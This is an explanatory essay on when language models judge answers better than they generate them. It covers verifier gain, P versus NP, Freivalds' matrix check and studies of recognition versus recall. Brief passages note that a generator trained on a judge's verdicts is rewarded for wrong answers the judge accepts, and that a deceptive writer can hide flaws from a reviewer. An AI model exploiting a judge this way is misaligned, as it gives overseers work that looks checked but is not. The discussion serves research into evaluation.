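# When language models judge better than they generate, and which properties of a task predict it

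## Generating, judging and the gap between them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text. People first used these models to produce answers, summaries, translations and code, but developers now also use them as judges. A model may grade another model's exam, screen training data, pick the best of several drafts or supply the reward signal for training a newer model. Sometimes the same model is both writer and judge. This practice rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Everyday experience supports the assumption (testing a key in a lock is quicker than cutting the key), and computer science has a precise version of it. For language models, checking is easier on some tasks but not on others, and occasionally it is harder.

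### Three jobs on one question

In one grade-school word problem, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes yesterday, and the task is to find how much she earned. *Generation* means producing an answer, ideally ten dollars. *Judging* means deciding whether a proposed answer to the question, such as six dollars, is correct, or which of two answers is better. Researchers also call this verification or discrimination. *Critique* means stating what is wrong with an answer, such as that the six-dollar answer treats 50 minutes as half an hour when it is five-sixths of an hour.

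A judge can give the right verdict on an answer without finding the mistake. It might reject six dollars, for example, because the figure looks low. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore require a critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra, that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A confirmed witness proves the answer wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if no critic finds one.

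### Measuring the gap

A model's accuracy at judging answers can't be compared directly with its accuracy at generating them, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but solves almost no word problems. A better method is to sample many answers, keep those that the judge accepts, and compare the average quality before and after this filtering.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, illustrate the method with the babysitting problem, five sampled answers and a rather poor judge.

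| Working | Result | In truth | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/60 of an hour is 0.833 hours, times 12 | 10 dollars | correct | accept |
| Five-sixths of an hour, times 12 | 10 dollars | correct | accept |
| 50 minutes taken as 0.5 hours, times 12 | 6 dollars | wrong | reject |
| 20 cents a minute, times 50 | 10 dollars | correct | reject |
| 0.5 hours, times 12, plus a 2-dollar bonus | 8 dollars | wrong | accept |

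Three of the five answers are correct, which is 60%. The judge accepts three answers, of which two are correct, which is 66.7%. The generation–verification gap is the difference, 6.7 percentage points. The judge rejects one correct calculation and accepts an answer that includes a bonus not mentioned in the question. Filtering by its verdicts still raises accuracy slightly, even though only three of the five verdicts are right.

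In general form, let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a generator f gives across all questions. A judge g scores each answer, and a weight function turns the score into a weight. Then:

gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

A filter assigns a weight of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Other weightings include an exponential one that corresponds to a common reinforcement learning update. On a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and true quality, divided by the average weight. It is positive exactly when the judge tends to give better answers more weight.

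The gap can also be negative, in which case filtering lowers accuracy. Song and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one of their verification formats, filtering with the largest model (72 billion parameters) raised the accuracy of the smallest model's answers by 24.9 points, while filtering with the smallest (half a billion parameters) lowered the accuracy of the largest model's answers by 4.1 points. The gap therefore depends on the generator, the judge and the task.

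The plain gap has a weakness when the generator is already good. At 99% accuracy it cannot exceed one point, and the few remaining errors are probably subtle. So Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which they compute for each question and then average:

relative gap = (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before)

In the babysitting example the judge recovers 6.7 of the 40 points available, a relative gap of one-sixth.

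### Verifier gain and the two error rates

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, arrive at nearly the same quantity by imagining a system that keeps drawing answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited draws, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. They define:

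verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Two error rates determine the result. The false acceptance rate, A, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the literature usually says false positive rate). The false rejection rate, R, is the share of correct answers that it rejects (false negative rate). The judge in the table accepts one of two wrong answers and rejects one of three correct ones, so A is 50% and R is 33%. If p is the share of all answers that are correct, then:

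precision = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A]

Putting in the numbers gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 66.7% again. Subtracting p and rearranging gives the gain itself:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(1 − R − A) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A]

Filtering helps whenever 1 − R is larger than A, meaning the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer, the accepted answers are 100% correct even if it rejects nine correct answers in ten, though the system has to draw more answers to make up for the rejections. False acceptances limit the share of accepted answers that are correct, and drawing more answers does not raise that limit.

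Real systems can draw only a limited number of answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) counts it as a failure if the judge accepts none of them, so the success rate is the judge's precision times the chance that it accepts at least one answer. For the babysitting judge, this is 40% with one draw, 56% with two and 62% with three. With only one or two draws, submitting the first answer without using the judge works better. Lu and colleagues tested their formula on all 144 pairings of twelve models, letting the judge reject up to ten attempts. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, much more closely at ten attempts than at three.

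Verifier gain and the generation–verification gap differ slightly. Song and colleagues compute the gap by reweighting the answers to each question separately, whereas Lu and colleagues compute verifier gain from precision over a whole dataset. Suppose half the questions are easy (90% of answers correct) and half are hard (10% correct), and a judge accepts 90% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones without looking at the answers. Its precision is 82% and overall accuracy is 50%, so its verifier gain is 32 points, but its gap on every question is zero. A large verifier gain may therefore partly reflect an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones.

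### Why judging accuracy misleads

Many studies report only a judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy is badly misleading when most answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to difficult problems and 5 are correct. A judge that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. Another judge accepts 4 of the 5 correct answers and 19 of the 95 wrong ones. It is only 80% accurate, but 4 of the 23 answers it accepts are correct, so filtering raises the share of correct answers from 5% to 17.4%.

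One remedy is to average the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy*. This gives the useless judge 50% and the useful one 80%. They describe two real judges of safety violations, on a test set where 8.3% of responses were violations. One judge had higher plain accuracy than the other, 90% against 85%, but lower balanced accuracy, 75% against 81%. Their argument for balanced accuracy is convincing for their purpose, which was to compare how often different models misbehave, but it does not settle which judge is better for filtering. The judge with 75% balanced accuracy had higher precision, 41% against 32%, and would have been better for collecting violations, given enough responses to sift.

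Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) use a different correction in *The Future of Facts*. From a judge's accuracy, they subtract the accuracy it would get by always giving the more common verdict. The judge that rejects everything then scores zero, as it should, but the judge that more than tripled the quality of the answers scores minus 15 points. This correction suits a user deciding whether to trust a single verdict, but it is too harsh on a judge used to filter answers.

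Papers use the term "generation–verification gap" in nearly opposite senses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), on creative writing, uses it much as Song and colleagues do, to mean that the response a model ranks highest among several of its own is better than a single draw. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) define it as the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, minus the share for which the judge selects a correct one. On the five babysitting answers, a perfect judge has a gap of 40 points by the first definition and zero by the second. Below, a large gap always means that the judge adds a lot.

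### The 2022 comparison

The question predates these formulas. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that help people find flaws in text. This help is useful only if a model can both recognize the flaws in an answer and put them into words, so they set out to measure generation, discrimination and critique on one scale.

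They fine-tuned models of five capability levels, training each on all three jobs together so that the writer had no knowledge that the critic lacked. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. Four synthetic tasks had answers that a program could check:

- adding two six-digit numbers
- 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula
- putting words in alphabetical order
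- RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about a text

The method was best-of-2 selection. For generation, they measured the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, they drew two answers, kept the one the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw, and measured its quality. For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, an outside checker (a person for summaries, a program for the synthetic tasks) rated how valid and severe each critique was, and they kept the answer with the less damaging critique. One way to express the result is the rate at which the selected answer beats a single draw. Generation scores 50% on that scale by construction. Perfect selection between two answers scores 75%, because half the time the better answer is the single draw itself, which counts as a tie, or half a win.

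Best-of-2 selection avoids both problems described above. It compares answers to the same question, so a judge gains nothing from knowing which questions are hard. Unlike plain accuracy, it also doesn't need adjusting when a stronger model makes fewer mistakes.

Discrimination and selection by critique both consistently beat generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. Which of the two did better depended on the task. Critique beat discrimination on addition and RACE. It did worse on summaries and 3-SAT, which suggests that the models could detect some flaws there that they did not articulate.

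That lead is somewhat suspect. The researchers made the model critique even perfect answers, and on the synthetic tasks the checking program discarded false critiques. A model could therefore claim that a correct sum had a wrong digit without penalty, whereas a mistaken verdict in the discrimination test counted in full. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the lead would vanish if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they did not test this. The shortfall on 3-SAT is harder to explain away, because critique had the same help there and still did worse than discrimination. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a parallel in models trained to reason at length before answering, which pass over an error in their written reasoning without comment and then correct it in the final answer.

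Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task, and gave an example from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file. There may be no gap for computing a hash, because the natural way to check one is to compute it again, but there may be an enormous gap for finding a file that matches a given hash.

Whether a model judges better than it generates can depend on the form of the output, even when the rule and the data stay the same. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". On a scale where 1 is perfect, models from 3 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.77 at judging words one at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 at listing all the words that fit. When asked instead to write the rule as a small program, they scored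 about 0.99, so generation now led judging by roughly as much as it had trailed before. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01.

### Three accounts

Researchers have proposed three explanations of why models judge better than they generate on some tasks but not on others. The first is that judging should be easy when a short procedure can confirm an answer that takes a long search to find, as in sudoku. The second is that models should judge well what their training data taught them to judge, however much computation the check takes. The third is that a model judges an answer largely by working out its own, so it will judge poorly when it could not have solved the problem.

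## The view that the cost of the formal check decides

If the first account is right, a judge should do better than a generator of the same ability on tasks where answers are hard to find but quick to check. Computer scientists formalized this idea decades before language models were used to grade answers.

### Sudoku, P and NP

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some digits filled in. The solver must fill in the rest so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Checking a finished grid means reading 27 groups of nine cells, or 243 lookups, and confirming that the original digits are still there. This takes the same effort however hard the puzzle was, while finding the solution can take far more. With 50 empty cells there are 9^50 ways to fill them, about 5 × 10^47. Good solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but on hard puzzles they still have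 to guess, follow the consequences and undo the guesses that fail.

The difference matters more as puzzles grow. On an n-by-n grid, the check takes about 3n² lookups. Computer scientists call a procedure fast, or "polynomial-time", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast procedure can solve. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, extra information that lets a fast procedure confirm it. For the question "can this grid be completed?", a completed grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the fast procedure can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP.

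Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The question has been open since 1971, as Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, after a proof that two algebraic counterparts of these classes differ.

How hard an answer is to check depends on what it claims. NP guarantees a short certificate only for "yes" answers. If a grid has no solution, there may be no short proof of that. A delivery route of 480 kilometres shows that a route under 500 kilometres exists, but not that it is the shortest.

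The asymmetry may carry over to language models, because a model writes its answer from left to right, and one wrong digit early in a grid can spoil everything after it. A judge receives the finished grid and can check it in any order.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the idea well beyond puzzles. He compares tasks by the time and effort they take, and gives examples in which checking is easier than solving, about as hard, or harder.

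| Task | Producing an answer | Checking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku or a crossword | many trials against the constraints | trivial |
| A website like Instagram | years of work by a team of engineers | a layperson can quickly see whether it works |
| BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online | often a search through hundreds of websites | a direct search for the proposed answer |
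| Adding two 900-digit numbers | working through all the digits | about the same work |
| Some data-processing programs | writing the program | following someone else's code takes as long |
| An essay | writing it | checking every statement may take longer |
| A new diet | one sentence | years of study |

The Instagram example works only for what a visitor can see. A layperson can tell that photos load but not that the site leaks passwords.

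Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests do much the same for a program. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a key helps by having models grade answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They scored agreement with the true grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key, so having the key mattered more than which model did the grading.

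Verifier's law is Wei's name for the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- people agree on which solutions are good
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks true quality
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem, rather than only pass or fail them

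Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This is weak evidence because, as he also says, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so researchers have few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. His other example, Google's AlphaEvolve, is more persuasive. It proposes solutions, scores them with a program and builds on the best. It has improved results on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one.

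In AlphaEvolve, though, a program does the checking. Verifier's law concerns what a model can learn from an outside checker, and a model could learn to solve Sudoku this way without learning to check a grid itself. The law also gives a reason to expect a smaller generation–verification gap on easily checked tasks: if training has made a model good at producing the answers, few errors remain for a judge to filter out.

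### How many answers are acceptable

Whether checking is easier than generating also depends on how many different answers would be correct. Chandak and colleagues show this with oracles, imaginary devices that always do one job correctly. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a generation oracle can also verify a submitted answer by producing the correct one and comparing the two. Verifying therefore cannot be much harder than generating. However, someone with only a verification oracle might have to submit every possible string to find the answer, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

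When a question has many correct answers, the first half of the argument fails. The generation oracle produces one correct answer, but a different submitted answer may be correct too. Generation meanwhile gets easier. If S is the set of possible answers and A the set of correct ones, then drawing answers at random and submitting each to the verification oracle succeeds after an average of

|S| / |A| draws.

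If one string in ten is correct, it takes ten draws on average to get a correct one. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to define.

Chandak and colleagues give an example using graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points turns one into the other. To produce two graphs with different structures, one can draw the first with three lines and the second with four. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs can take much more work, though Chandak and colleagues go beyond established theory when they call it NP-hard. Generation is easier than checking when there are many correct answers and the rule separating them from wrong ones is complicated. Having many correct answers is not enough by itself. Half of all whole numbers are odd, but checking whether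 a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

Chandak and colleagues also compared verification with generation in real models, using MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy at verification was close to accuracy at generation, and smaller models were worse at verifying. However, a model was counted as verifying a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others, each presented separately. A judge with a 95% chance of being right about each of ten options would succeed on only 60% of questions if its errors were independent. The result shows that verifying a whole question perfectly is about as hard as answering it, but a judge that falls well short of that can still be a useful filter.

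### Programs that halt and piles of sand

Checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that halts, since an empty one will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. In a more practical example from arithmetic, multiplying two large primes is quick, but no one knows a quick way to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes.

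One reply is that these examples wrongly assume the judge must decide every case correctly. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall". The judge can reject any pile that is not clearly tall enough. It can also reject any program that does not obviously halt, or any product of two primes submitted without the primes. Such a judge rejects many correct answers but accepts no wrong ones, which is enough for filtering to work as long as some answers are clear-cut.

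This reply is less convincing if the writer wants to deceive the judge. Someone hiding a security flaw in a program needs only one place to put it, while the reviewer has to examine the whole program. Defenders of easy checking answer that a second reviewer can search for flaws, and that confirming a specific flaw is usually quick. But confirming and fixing the flaws that are found never shows that none remain.

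The disagreement is largely about whether the judge can require answers that are easy to check. If it can, the halting problem is no obstacle. Judging is also easier because most errors by language models involve no deception. This changes when developers train a generator on a judge's verdicts, because training then rewards any wrong answer the judge accepts.

### Nine benchmarks compared

Lu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of tasks. They studied 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. They generated three themselves: 3-SAT, Sudoku and 4-by-4 matrix multiplication. The others are GSM8K, competition problems from AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination), commonsense questions from CSQA, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and two parts of the exam collection MMLU, on science and social science. Each judge saw a question and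 an answer, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. The comparison of tasks apparently uses the 21 models that were trained further after pretraining.

Verifier gain was higher on AIME, GSM8K, 3-SAT and Sudoku than on MMLU, CSQA, GPQA and matrix multiplication. Judges were also more accurate on the first group relative to how often models solved the problems. Lu and colleagues explain this largely by how much work it takes to check an answer. They write that Sudoku and 3-SAT take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to verify, while checking a factual answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

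One weakness of this explanation is that exponential solving time was only a conjecture, and for 3-SAT it is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. This changes little in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI tries every possibility on any formula a computer could store.

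The size of the problems matters more, because puzzles this small were hardly easier, in formal terms, to check than to solve. The 3-SAT formulas had between two and eight variables, so there were at most 256 assignments to try. Even with eight clauses, a random assignment satisfies such a formula about a third of the time. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, and a solver can usually fill each one by looking at the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. That takes 240 lookups, compared with 243 for a full check of the finished grid.

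The format of the answers may explain part of the pattern. MMLU, CSQA and GPQA are multiple-choice benchmarks, whereas the four tasks with higher gains require open answers. A judge could solve each problem itself and accept any answer that matches its own. If it is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, it accepts 13% of wrong answers to a question with four options, but only about 0.04% on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This judge gains more on AIME without using any shortcut.

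Self-verification is the biggest difficulty for this view. Lu and colleagues found that models gained little from judging their own answers on any of the nine benchmarks. But checking a Sudoku grid takes the same 243 lookups whoever filled it in, so judges that relied on this check and carried it out accurately should have caught their own errors too. Lu and colleagues instead found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. One possible reason for the small gains is that reasoning models already check their work while solving.

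### A shortcut for matrix products

Matrix multiplication is the only task in the lower group that involves calculation rather than knowledge. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a shortcut for verifying a matrix product in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say that verifying one "offers no such shortcut".

To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, choose a column r of random zeros and ones. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. For example, take

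A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates rows. The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so the check exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed.

The chance of missing an error is at most one half. Let D be AB − C, the table of errors. The check passes only if D times r is zero in every row. Suppose row i of D has a non-zero entry in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing its jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total for row i, so at most one of the two values makes that total zero. Each repetition with a new random column halves this bound, and 20 repetitions bring it below one in a million.

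Each repetition takes a number of operations proportional to n². Direct multiplication takes about n³, and the best possible method about n^2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026 and a proof in November that no method has a smaller exponent. Until then, nobody could rule out that multiplying matrices took almost as few operations as checking the product. The gap between multiplying and checking is now proved, but the much larger gap that researchers expect for Sudoku and 3-SAT will remain unproved until someone proves that P and NP differ.

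For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 repetitions of the check take about 80 million operations, against two billion for direct multiplication. For the 4-by-4 matrices that Lu and colleagues used, direct multiplication takes 112 operations and two repetitions take up to 104, yet two repetitions can still miss an error a quarter of the time. Lu and colleagues' remark is therefore nearly right for matrices of that size, though it is wrong in general.

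A model also might not use a shortcut even when one exists. Lu and colleagues asked the judges whether the answer was accurate, well reasoned and complete, but suggested no method, and they do not report whether any judge tried Freivalds' check. Even a model that knows the right procedure carries it out less reliably than a program does. If it misread one cell in a thousand, it would complete the 243 lookups for a Sudoku grid without a mistake only 78% of the time. Models have failed at such checks on Sudoku and on graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors.

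### Predictions for plans, code, summaries and facts

If the amount of computation a formal check takes determines whether models judge better than they generate, they should be much better at judging plans than at making them. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. Checking one means applying its 20 actions in order, confirming that each is possible, and seeing whether the goal holds at the end. The prediction covers only whether a plan works, because confirming that no shorter plan exists may require another long search.

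On this view, a judge of code should do very well if it has thorough tests. If it can only read the program, it should have little advantage over a programmer, and none when the code is as hard to follow as to write. It should also be better at showing that a program is wrong, which takes only one failing input, than at showing that it is right.

Summaries should show a small or negative gap. A passage has many acceptable summaries, so writing one is fairly easy, but a judge has to compare every statement with the source and look for omissions. The 2022 comparison at OpenAI counts against this prediction, because its models were better at choosing between two summaries than at writing one.

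Factual questions should show almost no gap between judging and generating when the judge relies on memory. Nothing in a city's name shows that it is a country's capital, so a judge that doesn't know the capital cannot check the answer. A judge with a search engine can check the same answer much more easily, as in Wei's BrowseComp example.

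## The view that training exposure decides

On the second account, a model's chance of judging an answer correctly depends on whether its training text contained the relevant facts, or many examples of people checking that kind of answer. A model that has read a thousand times that Paris is the capital of France is therefore much more likely to judge that claim correctly than one that has never read it, even though the formal check is the same for both.

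### Retrieval in place of computation

Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University defend a strong version of this view. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out that people who expect models to check better than they solve have borrowed the idea from complexity theory. But a model may not work through a procedure step by step. If it instead produces text that resembles its training data, which they call approximate retrieval, the number of steps is "largely irrelevant". A model that calls a Sudoku grid correct because it looks like other finished grids has not made the 243 lookups, so it doesn't benefit from there being so few.

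This would explain why GPT-4 rejected 97% of correct plans for a block-stacking puzzle when the puzzle used disguised vocabulary and 15% when it used the ordinary wording. But on this view, complexity is irrelevant only to the extent that models retrieve from their training data. AI systems have since proved previously unproved theorems, so they cannot always be retrieving whole answers. They may still retrieve individual steps, including the steps of a familiar check.

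The argument also does not establish whether a model will judge or generate better, since it can retrieve from its training text when doing either. The answer depends on whether that text contained more good solutions or more good verdicts for the given task.

Song and colleagues make a milder claim. They found that most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Many of the same models did gain on GSM8K, where checking has less of a formal advantage. They suggest that models probably read a lot of mathematics checking during pretraining but little Sudoku checking, and that smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to make up for it. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. Exposure alone also cannot explain why the largest Qwen-2 model gained 17 points on Sudoku and the next largest gained none, unless the larger one learned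 more from the same kind of text.

### Filtering a model's own trivia answers

Factual questions are a cleaner test because answering them takes memory and hardly any reasoning. Song and colleagues assumed that a model can recall any fact it has learned, so they expected no gap between judging and generating on these questions.

The researchers used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question 128 times. The same model then rated each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and the researchers kept the top-rated fifth. The four Qwen-2 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of questions correctly, and filtering changed these figures by between −0.06 and +0.79 percentage points. Across 21 models and two ways of setting the threshold for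 keeping answers, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to the same gain of 0.79.

The method did raise the same four models' accuracy on GSM8K by 2.4 to 5.3 points. However, a judge can examine the working in an answer to a word problem, whereas a trivia answer is usually just a name or a date. Repetition may also matter, because if a model gives the same wrong name 128 times, the judge has no better answer to choose.

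A clear weakness of the result is that the judges gave their verdicts on trivia without reasoning first. On GSM8K, judging without reasoning lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.6 points, while letting it reason before a yes-or-no verdict raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Judges that reasoned might also have found more errors in the trivia answers.

### Teaching models invented facts

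Nobody outside a model's developers knows how often a given fact appeared in its training data, and even the developers would struggle to count. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts in areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact, then trained eight open models on the sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, with two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

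After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers tested recall by asking a model to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, and recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali was the cure. Neither kind of question appeared in those sentences. Because models tend to agree with proposed answers, they also asked whether the answer was *incorrect*.

Recognition came before recall in all eight models. At one stage a model could judge the facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. With more training, recall usually caught up, though it never did in the smallest Phi-4 model. Training loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily throughout without showing the gap between recognition and recall.

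The recognition test was fairly lenient. To check whether models would accept Hoibalbali as a cure for anything, the researchers asked about real diseases such as malaria. They didn't pair an invented drug with a different invented disease, because such a question has no defined answer. A model could therefore pass by learning that two strange names belong together, without learning that one cures the other.

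Next they trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall, especially in the larger models and in those that had been trained on the invented facts for longer.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with real facts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its score for answering in its own words fell from 63% to 44%, while its score on multiple-choice versions of the same questions barely changed. Much of this fall came from the form of the answers rather than from forgetting. In a sample of 300 answers that had gone from right to wrong, 77% were too wordy or in the wrong format, and showing the model four examples first recovered 90% of them. The form of the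 answers is less likely to explain Davidson and colleagues' results, because they counted any answer that contained the invented name as correct.

In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer, as if the fact had changed. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions. When asked to judge answers, they accepted the new one but also kept accepting the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had marked the old answer as wrong, and real news often omits this too. For example, an article about a new prime minister need not mention that the previous one has left office.

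### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues derive three regimes of exposure from these experiments. If a fact appears too rarely in training, the model can neither recall nor recognize it. With somewhat more exposure, the model can recognize the fact but not recall it, and with enough exposure it can do both.

They looked for the same regimes in commercial models, where they could not control the training. They chose three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that get very different amounts of press coverage: S&P 500 closing values, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. Recent years also get more coverage online than earlier ones. The wrong answers were close to the truth, with false closing values within 2% of the real ones and false basketball scores off by up to ten points.

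The regimes appeared in the expected order. Models often failed at both recall and recognition on older events, recognized more than they could recall for events in between, and did well at both on recent ones. This progression happened earliest for share prices and later for basketball. Models never fully reached the third regime for lottery numbers.

The averages are less persuasive. A model that recalled a share k of the facts and tossed a coin whenever it had to judge the rest would be right in

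k + (1 − k)/2

of its verdicts. The last column below applies this formula to each model's recall.

| Model | Recall | Judging | Recall plus coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

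Five of the six models are within two points of the coin-tossing figure, and the sixth is well below it. So on average, the models show no sign of recognizing facts they could not recall. Davidson and colleagues also report wider gaps for smaller models in each family. But they calculate the gap by subtracting recall from judging accuracy, so a model with no knowledge of the facts would have a gap of 50 points from guessing alone.

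Some of the data do show real recognition. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled half the scores, so guessing on the rest would give it 75% accuracy at judging. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. Suppose it judges two scores for one of these games, one correct and one wrong. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither otherwise. When it accepts exactly one, it is right about 97% of the time.

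Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, to look for the multi-verse state in commercial models. They asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. Models were better at rejecting random songs from the top ten than songs that had held the position a week earlier or later. As they suggest, these errors may be left over from outdated facts. But a song at number three one week is often near number three the next, so a vague memory of the chart would produce the same errors.

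### Own answers and outside candidates

Song and colleagues found no gap between judging and generating on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a clear one, at least in the controlled experiments. Davidson and colleagues suggest that training covered the Natural Questions facts so well that the models could recall them as well as they could recognize them. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, since even the largest Qwen-2 model got more than half of its answers wrong. The explanation could still be partly true if the models had learned some facts thoroughly and others not at all, with few in between.

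A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, including the correct one half of the time. Davidson and colleagues also defined a measure for a model judging its own answers, but they did not test the usual method of drawing many answers and keeping the best.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models dictionary-style definitions and asked for the word. For the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The intended word was "unilateralism", which the model picked out of four options in every order the researchers tried. Filtering its own 21 answers would not help, because they are all the same wrong word, but the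 model can recognize "unilateralism" if someone else proposes it.

Among English words that a model never produced in 21 attempts, those it could reliably pick from four options outnumbered those it could not by about 11 to 1. Picking the right option does not prove that the model had learned the word, since a good definition may reveal the answer. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a tempting wrong one, models chose the wrong one in 28% to 41% of cases. The researchers therefore added a test without options, in which they told the model the word's first letter. This raised its success by 50 points over trying again without the hint.

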